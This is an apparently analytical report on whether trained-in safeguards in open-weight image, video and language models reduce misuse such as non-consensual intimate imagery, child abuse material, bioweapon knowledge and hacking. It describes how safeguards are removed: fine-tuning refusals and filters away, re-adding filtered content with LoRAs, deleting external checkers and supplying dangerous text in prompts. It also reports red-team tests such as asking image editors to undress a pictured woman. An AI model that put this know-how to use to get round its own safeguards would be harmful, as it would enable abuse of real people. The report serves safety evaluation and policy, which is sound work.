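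### Models made for fine-tuning

Black Forest Labs continued this approach with a newer open model on 15 October 2026. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a 5.6-billion-parameter model that can run on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. The company released a faster version for making pictures and a base version for fine-tuning, under the new FLUX Kommunity License. Popular tools supported LoRA training from the first day.

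Black Forest Labs says it filtered the training data, applied targeted safety training and had Cinder evaluate both the base version and the version most people would use to make pictures, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Testing the base version was sensible, because a developer could easily have skipped it.

A model made for fine-tuning needs to learn new subjects quickly, but a tamper-resistant restriction has to make some subjects slow to learn. A model can do both if the resistance is selective, as in the immunisation method GIFT, but the developer has to build in and test that selectivity. Safety training that only lowers the violation rate at release doesn't provide it.

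Krea, a creative software company, released Krea 2 in June 2026, with two open versions called Raw and Turbo. In the model's documentation, Krea suggests training a LoRA on Raw and then using it with Turbo. It also reports filtering some harmful content from the training data, fine-tuning against harmful requests, and testing the models internally and externally for sexual content, non-consensual intimate imagery and risks to children. Krea concludes that both versions showed "high resilience", but gives no numbers and doesn't name the outside testers.

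Krea describes Raw as the version from before "additional post-training and fine-tuning", but doesn't specify whether the safety fine-tuning came before or after that point. If it came after, people who start from Raw get a model that never had this restriction. A LoRA trained on Raw could also affect the restriction when applied to Turbo, but Krea reports no test of this combination.

The account of the training data is also incomplete. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues list five kinds of image that they removed before the first stage of training, such as duplicates and AI-generated pictures. They describe these as the only things they filtered out, and harmful content isn't among them. The list is mainly about picture quality, so it may omit a safety step that the documentation covers. For a later stage, they also removed some groups of images that reviewers considered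 "problematic", but they don't explain what the problem was.

The same team worked to make sure that Krea 2 could draw well-known people. They worried that their sampling might discard rare actors and athletes, so they searched their image captions for about five million subjects from Wikipedia and favoured images of the rare ones. This helps users who want accurate pictures of historical figures, but it also improves the likenesses that NCII combines with nudity. Preventing NCII of these people therefore depends on the restrictions on sexual content.

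Krea's licence (2026) also requires a filter and gives examples of acceptable measures, including the original Stable Diffusion safety checker from 2022, newer classifiers, commercial moderation services and human review. Rando and colleagues had found the Stable Diffusion checker unsuitable for applications with high safety standards. Krea doesn't endorse any of its examples and asks for "reasonable and appropriate" measures, so installing the old checker might not always be enough. A user who breaches the licence must destroy every copy of the model, but Krea would have to rely on the user to do it.

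The table compares what the developers report. "Not stated" means the model's documentation and licence don't mention the measure. "Not checked" means the comparison leaves the question open.

| Measure | FLUX.2 | FLUX 3 Image Klein | Krea 2 | Qwen-Image | HunyuanImage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Nudity, pornography and known CSAM | Yes, details not checked | "Certain categories of harmful content" | Not checked | Not checked |
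| Safety fine-tuning | Several rounds | Yes | Yes, unclear for Raw | Not checked | Not checked |
| Outside testing | Cinder | Cinder, both versions | Yes, testers not named | Not checked | Not checked |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | Not measured | Not checked | Not stated | Not checked | Not checked |
| Filter supplied with the open model | Yes | Not checked | Not stated | Not checked | Not checked |
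| Filter or review required by licence | Yes, except for the 4B models | Not checked | Yes | No for versions before 2026 | Not checked |

invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba released the pre-2026 versions of Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0. Hunyuan Image 3.0 did badly on Cinder's prompts, but that result doesn't show which safeguards Tencent tried.

### When the company runs every filter

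OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 has similar layers, but OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the request and can refuse it. A separate monitoring model then checks the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and can stop the image model from running. If the image model produces a picture, the monitoring model checks that too before the user sees it.

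OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures. The table shows results for the stronger of the image model's two versions. "Safe picture" means that the system responded to the request with an allowed picture.

| Prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

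Blocking provided nearly all the protection against sexual content. About a tenth of the prompts led to a safe picture, and the filters stopped about 99.4% of the rest. Without the filters, as many as 89.6% of the prompts might have produced an unsafe picture. The true figure could be lower, because the system refused some prompts before the image model generated anything.

The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one unsafe picture shown, compared with four for the previous version (2.07%). OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown were statistically significant and that its automated labels may contain errors. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the system would resist someone who adapted to each refusal. Such a person would, however, have to keep trying on a service that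 OpenAI monitors.

These figures can't be compared directly with Cinder's results for FLUX.2 because the prompts and judges were different. OpenAI also measured a model with all its filters in place, while Black Forest Labs' main comparison was of the models themselves. That difference reflects what each company controls, since OpenAI can rely on its filters to catch what the image model draws, while a developer that publishes weights can't.

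Black Forest Labs also runs hosted models, using its own filters and others from Microsoft and the moderation company Hive. It offers its newest model, FLUX 3.1 Image, through its own service, according to its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). It also licenses FLUX weights to companies that want to fine-tune them and run them on their own computers.

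## Have trained-in restrictions reduced misuse?

Black Forest Labs' tests of FLUX.2 measured how often a model produces prohibited images on request, but they can't show whether people end up making fewer of them. The best available comparison for that is between Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, because Stability AI trained version 1 on data that included sexual images and filtered many of them out for version 2.

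Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, the model-sharing site, for images made with each version, using the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". The searches returned at least 179,345 hits for version 1 and its derivatives and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1. The real gap may be wider, because one search reached Civitai's limit of 100,000 displayed results. The site also held 37,075 NSFW models that users had fine-tuned from version 1, but only 186 from version 2. Kamachee and colleagues call this a "notable empirical success story of data filtering".

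### How much of the gap is popularity?

Few people built anything on version 2, so it would have few NSFW models even if the filter had no effect. Kamachee and colleagues also give the ratio of NSFW models to other models, which was 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. Dividing each version's NSFW count by its ratio gives the approximate number of other models.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 ÷ version 2 |
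|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Other models (calculated) | 75,700 | 930 | 81 |
| NSFW models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

The 199-fold gap is therefore the product of two smaller ones:

$$199\approx 81\times 2.45$$

Version 1 had 199 times as many NSFW models built on it as version 2, but it was also more popular, with 81 times as many harmless models. For every harmless model, it had about two and a half times as many NSFW models as version 2 did. About one in three of all models built on version 1 was NSFW, compared with one in six for version 2, which is a real difference but much smaller than 199 to 1.

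We can't correct the image counts in the same way without a count of harmless images. If harmless images also differed by a factor of 81, the 1,400-fold gap would shrink to about 17-fold, but we have no particular reason to think they did.

The adjustment may also remove part of the filter's effect. If the filter made version 2 unpopular, it also caused some of the 81-fold difference. In that case, its effect on the number of NSFW models built on version 2 is between 2.5-fold and 199-fold, depending on how much of the unpopularity it caused.

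The filtering of NSFW images from Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data certainly caused some of the model's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues found a Reddit user who wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". The filter also made ordinary pictures of people worse, which would have put off users who had no interest in nudity. But another Reddit user complained that version 2.0 also did badly with celebrities and artists, which Stability AI attributed to the new text encoder. Version 1 also had a three-month head start, during which hobbyists built tools and fine-tuned models for it.

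Version 2.1 is a partial test of whether the filter drove users away. Stability AI loosened the filter drastically after two weeks and reported better anatomy as a result. If the filter had been the only problem, users should have come back, but the counts for version 2 are low even though they include models built on 2.1. Perhaps users kept their first impression of version 2, or perhaps the other causes mattered more. Including 2.1 also makes the comparison less clear, because Kamachee and colleagues describe version 2 as trained without NSFW data, whereas 2.1 was trained on any image that the detector was less than 98% sure was NSFW.

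Emad Mostaque had told critics of the filter that they could fine-tune the missing content back in. Judging by the 186 NSFW models, some of them did.

### Less misuse of one model, or less misuse?

Even if the filter caused the entire gap, the counts show only that people seldom used version 2 for sexual images. The total number of sexual images may not have fallen, because version 1 was still available. Suppose that 1,000 people want to make such images with a new model and its filter stops them all. If 950 carry on with the old model and 50 give up, NSFW use of the new model falls by 100%, but total NSFW use falls by only 5%. The Civitai counts measure the drop for the new model, but misuse depends on the total.

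The available totals for misuse all rose. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by ActiveFence, an online safety company, that forum threads about making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Graphika, which studies online networks, found that 34 services selling such images had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, ten months after the release of version 2. Threads and visits are a better measure of interest than of abuse, and nobody knows how high the figures would have been without the filter. But they provide no evidence that filtering one model reduced total misuse.

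The timing helps explain why. In the first weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, people who misused it for NCII mostly made pictures of celebrities, whose faces the model could already generate. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method released in September 2022, let users train the model to generate any person's face from three to five photographs. Hobbyists then added easier interfaces and models fine-tuned on sexual images, and others used these to build dozens of "nudifier" apps, which make a person in an uploaded photograph appear nude. Much of this work had started on version 1 before version 2 came out in November.

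A filter on version 1 would probably have mattered far more, because nobody could download a comparable model in August 2022. Offenders would have had to train the model on sexual content before they could misuse it.

### The argument that restrictions are futile

Kamachee and colleagues reject some people's view that a developer gains nothing by restricting a new model while permissive models circulate, mainly because they think small obstacles stop a lot of people. They call this view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and Stable Diffusion 2 looks like a good example of it.

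Their main evidence comes from film and music piracy. Anyone who looks hard enough can find pirated copies, yet one study they cite found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. They expect obstacles to work particularly well against NCII because so many of the people who make it are minors. Cases collected in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) support the point about minors. More than 80% of the people arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024 were teenagers, and in a Spanish case from 2023, 11 boys were involved in making or sharing fake nudes of 20 girls.

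The piracy evidence supports restrictions on hosting and search better than restrictions in the model's weights, because search engines made pirated copies of the films harder to find while the films remained as easy to copy as before.

The people who commit this abuse also don't usually handle the model weights themselves. A schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate, for example, is more likely to open an app. Only the app's operator has to get around a trained-in restriction, and only once. The 34 services Graphika studied averaged about 700,000 visitors each, so even a few days' work by each operator would be trivial per visitor.

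The argument from friction is stronger if many operators run models unmodified, and the evidence from Hugging Face below suggests that some do. Restrictions can also prevent accidental nudity and keep abusive uses out of the mainstream. Kamachee and colleagues add that safeguards help lawmakers target people who deliberately get around them, since nobody removes a restriction by mistake in order to make a sexual image.

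Their last argument is about network effects. The first widely available model attracts tools, tutorials and a community, which shape what comes later, so an early developer's choices have a lasting influence. This is persuasive, but it also implies that restrictions are valuable in the first good model of its kind and much less valuable in the second, because by then the community has settled on a permissive one. A later restricted model can only win those users over if it is so much better that they want to switch.

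### Wan 2: filtered and widely used

Video generators gave developers another chance to be early. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten families of open video models, each with over 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month, and counted how often each came up in searches of sites for AI images and video. For each model they calculated

$$R=\frac{\text{its share of NSFW search results}}{\text{its share of other search results}}$$

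A value above 1 means that the model is more prominent in NSFW results than elsewhere. Alibaba's Wan 2.x had the highest average. Its results were:

| Where they searched | Share of other results | Share of NSFW results | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Reddit forums | 16% | 40% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and an archive of Civitai | 41% | 62% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 91% | 94% | 1.04 |

According to its technical report, Alibaba computed NSFW scores for all of Wan's training data and removed inappropriate content. The report does not specify the detector, the threshold or the number of videos removed. Kamachee and colleagues asked for details and got no reply. They conclude that the filter was not a strong safeguard.

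The table firmly supports the claim that people used Wan heavily for sexual videos. It is less clear that they used it disproportionately, since Wan accounted for nearly all videos on Civitai, sexual or not. The measure is also noisy. LTX-Video scored 0.04 on Reddit, 2.33 for models on Civitai and 0.17 for videos there. Its average is below 1, but Kamachee and colleagues list it with Wan among the models used disproportionately for NSFW content.

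Wan's filter may have been too lenient, leaving the released model able to produce sexual videos. Or it may have worked well until users fine-tuned the content back in; Civitai hosts thousands of LoRAs that make video models better at NSFW content. We can't tell from search counts which happened. Someone would have to test the original Wan and then measure how much training it needed to produce sexual videos.

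The developers of Wan and Stable Diffusion 2 both filtered their training data, but users abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 and adopted Wan to make the kind of content its developer had tried to remove. This is plausibly because Stable Diffusion 2 was competing with a permissive model that many people liked better, whereas Wan was good enough at video that users found it worth adding what the filter had taken out. If so, a model's quality and its competition can affect its misuse more than whether its developer filtered the data.

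### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

Most people who use an open model never download it. Hugging Face lets anyone create a web page, called a Space, where visitors can run a model for free. In July 2026 the site had 1.5 million Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests of Spaces by AI Forensics, a European non-profit.

The researchers started with external filters. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. Most of that 3% used the safety checker that Stability AI had shipped with the first Stable Diffusion four years earlier.

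The researchers next tested whether the models themselves would undress people in pictures. They took the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces, gave each an AI-generated picture of a woman, and asked in six plain words for the same picture with her topless. Seven of the nine complied. The test was small, with nine models and one prompt, but a model that fails it can hardly have an effective restriction against undressing people. The other two might have complied if the request had been worded differently.

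The researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to see what people would ask for. Visitors got an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those aimed to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, which is about 650 requests, or three in five of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% of these. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor, which is about 50 in a week. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

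Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. But it could be too high. To protect privacy, they didn't record who sent each request, so someone who kept getting error messages and sent ten versions of a request counts ten times. Someone who only wanted to remove a background would probably have given up sooner. People whom ChatGPT had already refused may also be more likely to try an unknown tool. A language model sorted the requests, with manual checks on a sample. The researchers couldn't tell how many pictures showed real people. The figure measures demand at a few free image editors and is weak evidence about Hugging Face as a whole.

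The source code audit excluded private Spaces. It may also have missed filtering done by outside services, which a Space's code might not reveal.

This is the most encouraging evidence so far for trained-in restrictions, even though the models did badly. People who build Spaces are often just showing off a new model, and almost none of them add a filter. The model's own restrictions are then the only ones in place, and visitors can't fine-tune them away. If a developer trained its model to refuse to undress people, that training would protect people whenever a hobbyist put the model online without a filter.

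### Can the host check its tools?

Hugging Face's rules already ban sexual content made without consent. In a letter to the company published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cited press reports of its response. According to those reports, the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it, but maintained that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked it to explain the obstacles and state how many tools it had removed. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, a police reporting service and the media regulator.

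The company's technical objection has some force. Anyone can write the code for a Space, so there is no single point at which Hugging Face could intercept every prompt. But it could test the tools instead. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, describe a prototype that submits a test picture to a Space, asks for an undressed version and examines the result. It looks for two things:

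$$\text{face match}(x_{\text{in}},x_{\text{out}})\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\text{sexual content}(x_{\text{out}})\ge\nu$$

Here x_in is the test picture, x_out is the output picture, and τ and ν are thresholds the tester picks. Requiring a face match is sensible because NCII involves an identifiable person, and it avoids flagging tools that draw nudes of imaginary people.

At the time, 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used a software framework that lets a program operate them. The prototype found several that would undress the person in the picture. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, that the test can miss sexualised pictures of clothed people, and that it doesn't cover tools that can draw a celebrity without a photograph. A Space's owner could also change the code after the Space passed the test. Still, a host that ran such a test regularly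 could find the worst of its popular tools without reading users' prompts.

### What the most determined offenders use

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks down child sexual abuse material (CSAM), monitor forums on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. They report that open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them offline, without moderation, and train them on abuse images.

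Some of these forums ban anyone who tries to use a company's hosted model, such as xAI's Grok Imagine. Their members worry that the company could keep records and that the police could trace them. Monitoring is therefore part of what makes closed models safer against misuse by this group, and restrictions in the weights can't reproduce it.

Offenders also share the work of adapting models. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models, including some that produced likenesses of known victims of abuse and child actors. Once one forum member undoes a trained-in restriction, other members can use the modified model. But the analysts' findings are about open models in general and don't show whether offenders choose those with the weakest restrictions.

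The charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. It found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024. These numbers depend partly on where analysts look, and they omit material that offenders keep on their own computers or send through encrypted channels. But better searching alone cannot explain such a large increase in videos, which coincided with the arrival of good open video generators. Any restrictions the developers placed on those models did not prevent the increase.

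### What Civitai's ban achieved

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models when it banned models of real people in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users re-uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face, only about a tenth of the number deleted, so the re-uploads don't prove that bans don't work. However, copies probably exist elsewhere too, and the people who saved them presumably chose the ones most in demand.

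The re-uploaded models were also harder to find. Their uploaders gave them bland names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them, and people needed to know about a separate website that listed them. This is the kind of friction that Kamachee and colleagues have in mind, and it would stop many teenagers but few members of the Discord group that organised the archive.

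Hugging Face's policy didn't explicitly forbid models that imitate real people, and these models have lawful uses, such as satire. The company was slow to act even on clearer cases. In July 2025 it removed only some of the deepfake models that a journalist had reported for breaking its rules, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

A host enforces a ban by deleting model weights, but it can delete only the copies on its own servers. Civitai's experience suggests that one host's ban works much better if other hosts adopt it too.

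### Which laws reach the weights?

Laws against sharing fake nudes apply to pictures and leave the models alone. Several newer measures go further.

In the UK, the Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating child abuse images. In March 2026 the bill was in its later stages in the House of Lords, and the Internet Watch Foundation expected it to become law within weeks. It would regulate model weights more directly than any other measure, because it covers possession. The police could charge someone for having a LoRA trained to produce abuse images, even if they found no images. A general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion would presumably fall outside the offence until somebody adapted it for that purpose.

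As of March, the EU was still negotiating a similar rule for models designed to produce CSAM, as part of a revised directive on child sexual abuse.

The EU's separate ban on undressing tools is part of a package of amendments to the AI Act. It prohibits AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, to take effect on 2 December. Bouchaud and Semenzin noted in July that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still had to adopt it formally.

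Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, argues that a ban on apps will miss tools further upstream, such as those on Hugging Face. That is a fair worry about enforcement, but the clause on reasonable safeguards seems broad enough to cover a Space that undresses people on request. The clause less obviously covers a file of weights, which does nothing until someone builds a system around it.

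Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that, according to Kamachee and colleagues, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards.

| Measure | Position at the latest date given above | Does it reach model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | In force since May 2025 | Yes, on Civitai's own servers |
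| UK offence for abuse-image generators | Before the House of Lords, March 2026 | Yes, including privately held files made or adapted for abuse images |
| EU directive on child sexual abuse | Under negotiation, March 2026 | Yes, if the model was designed for abuse images |
| EU ban on undressing tools | Approved by Parliament, awaiting the Council, July 2026 | Clearly reaches tools and services; uncertain for weights alone |
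| Arkansas Act 827 | Enacted April 2025 | Reaches the developer, but not copies already downloaded |

The two laws that ask for "reasonable safeguards" could influence how developers train open models. A court would have to decide whether an external filter is reasonable when anyone who downloads the model can delete the filter. If the court decides it isn't, a developer would need to filter its training data or change the weights to suppress the model's ability to make prohibited images, and might have to show that the restriction survives some fine-tuning. The UK offence could instead apply to users who restore what a developer removed, since adapting a model to make abuse images would itself be a crime.

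## Do the same results hold for open language models?

Developers of open language models use the same kinds of restriction as developers of image models. Some supply a separate classifier that checks prompts and answers, much as Stability AI supplied the safety checker, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. Most train the model to refuse certain requests, which resembles concept erasure and the safety fine-tuning of FLUX.2 because the model keeps the ability to fulfill those requests but learns not to use it. Some also filter the training text, as Stability AI filtered the training images for Stable Diffusion 2.

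Refusals in open language models have taken little effort to remove. The evidence on filtering is more mixed, and some of it is much more encouraging than the results for images.

### Training models without dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They wanted to know whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone tried to add it.

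The researchers used another language model to list technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological weapons. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This search needed little computing and cleared over 91% of the documents. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

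For all the filtered models, the researchers removed every flagged document from the main stage of training, 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final stage, they again removed everything flagged for one version, which was 9.4% of the documents. For another version, they kept the flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless, nearly half of them, and removed 5.0% of the total. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, as Stability AI did with its first threshold of 0.1.

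The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

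Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. By contrast, when image developers filtered out nudity, their models got worse at ordinary pictures of people. But the language models' main test of general knowledge left out biology, so it doesn't measure what a student of virology would lose. Tests of concept erasure often leave out closely related subjects too.

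The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the collection of documents that had supplied the word list. This took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. By comparison, Creţu and colleagues needed 16 minutes on one graphics card to undo most of the effect of filtering children out of an image model's training data.

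One of the safeguards added after training was circuit breaking, a rough counterpart of concept erasure. It trains LoRAs to scramble the internal activity that harmful text sets off in the model. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until the researchers fine-tuned the model. It then wore off quickly, even when they used harmless encyclopedia articles, much as image models could depict erased celebrities again after training on pictures of other people. Fine-tuning on the same articles didn't bring back harmful knowledge in the filtered models, because they had none hidden to recover.

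### Text supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at answering even with the abstract in the prompt. The researchers found that combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

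This weakness matters more now that many language models can search the web. As the researchers point out, anyone who can find a dangerous paper can also read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. It could still help a reader who doesn't understand the paper. Image editors have a similar weakness, since a user can upload a photograph that gives FLUX.2 the likeness of a person who wasn't in its training data.

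The researchers also had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then mixed the rewritten documents into the final stage of training. Adding them gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

Their models were also small and not trained to chat, and the researchers stopped training when the model trained on unfiltered data got half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions right. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the data left after filtering.

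### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model. In October 2026, it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training but kept general coding tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

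Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes Moonshot's account of the filtering. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. It traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Moonshot removed both, then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

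Moonshot also tested a version trained without the filtering, so this is one of the few direct measurements of the effect of filtering in a large commercial model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
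| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one Kimi model to the next. The removal prevented

$$\frac{90.5-81.0}{90.5-33.3}=\frac{9.5}{57.2}\approx 17\%$$

of that rise. Kimi K3 really was a weak hacker by the standards of the time. In a UK and US government assessment in July, it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That was a different test from Moonshot's, so the closeness of 32.2% and 33.3% means little. About three months later, Moonshot had a filtered model that could solve four in five of its own hacking tasks.

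The effect on someone using the model is modest. Suppose every task is equally hard and attempts are independent. Solving 90.5% of tasks within three attempts then means a single attempt succeeds 54% of the time, and solving 81% means 43%. For a 95% chance of success, the measure Creţu and colleagues used, a user would need 6 attempts with the released model instead of 4. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some may have become much harder and others no harder at all. One version's score of 90.5% is also close to the maximum, so harder tasks might show a bigger gap.

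Unlike the released version, the unfiltered one would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test, so the removal did keep Moonshot from publishing a stronger hacking model than an existing open rival. However, attackers can still use DeepSeek's model.

Much of the ability survived, partly because the filter came late in training. According to Kimi's launch post, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. Stability AI, by contrast, trained Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch. But K3's knowledge can't fully explain the result, because the filtered model scored nearly 48 points higher than K3. Either the filter missed a lot of security material or the model got better at hacking by getting better at programming. The second explanation is very plausible, because finding a flaw in a program means reading the code, working out what it does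 and testing ideas about where it breaks, which programmers also do when they fix bugs.

Removing more of a model's ability to find software flaws could also hurt honest users. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. Defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, so a filter can't easily remove the skill for attackers alone.

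### Fine-tuning for harm before release

Before publishing the weights of its open model in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if a capable attacker fine-tuned it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a serious assessment of an open model should cover the ways people could feasibly modify it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They made internal versions that no longer refused requests, then trained some to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, with access to a web browser, and others at hacking. OpenAI did not release these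 versions.

On one biology test, the release version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the harmful fine-tuning, it beat the human experts. A developer who had tested only the release version would have reported a score of zero. The model remained worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

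Overall, the modified gpt-oss models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The modified models were only slightly better at biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it was, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rivals for harm. However, judging each release against what is already public lets every developer go slightly beyond the best open model. Many small steps can then add up to a large one, and no single release looks responsible for it. OpenAI's other standard avoids this problem by setting a fixed level of danger that the modified model must not reach.

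The same approach would work for image models, and would fill the gap in Black Forest Labs' evaluation of FLUX.2.

### Why halving the biology made little difference

To reduce the dangerous knowledge in gpt-oss, OpenAI had also removed harmful text from its training data with a filter reused from an earlier model, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that was about as good on general tests but hadn't had its biology data cut in the same way. After refusals were trained away in both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability.

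At first sight, this contradicts O'Brien and colleagues. But they removed nearly everything they could find on the subject, whereas half of OpenAI's biology data remained. If a fact appears in n documents and a filter removes each one with probability d, the fact disappears completely with probability

$$d^{\,n}$$

If a fact appears in 20 documents and half of the collection is removed at random, the chance of losing every copy is about one in a million. If 99% is removed, the chance is 82%. These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't learn every fact it sees once, but they show why halving a collection can leave nearly all its facts in place. Image filters have the same problem. Creţu and colleagues' filter missed a small share of the pictures of children, and those were enough for a model to learn from.

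Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in their result, because if extra biology text makes little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. The comparison supports few other conclusions, since gpt-oss and o4-mini were built separately and may have differed in other ways.

### Pictures and instructions

Partial restrictions are more useful in biology than in image generation, where one success in a dozen attempts is enough. A fake nude of a real woman harms her once somebody shares it, and a sexual image of a child is illegal in many places as soon as it exists. A text about a pathogen causes no harm until someone obtains materials, works in a laboratory and gets the steps right. The person who made an image can also see at once whether it worked, whereas a novice can't tell whether a protocol from a partly retrained model contains a serious mistake.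 Hacking falls somewhere in between, because an exploit is text, but a computer can run it immediately and the model can use the result to try again.

This difference doesn't rescue external filters, which people can skip whatever the model produces.

The pessimistic finding about filtering applies less well to language models, because it depends on how easily an attacker can get the missing material. Unlike the pictures needed to retrain an image model, expert text on biological weapons is scarce, and O'Brien and colleagues think this scarcity is a bigger obstacle than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. However, the scarcity would no longer protect anyone once one person had retrained the model and shared the result.

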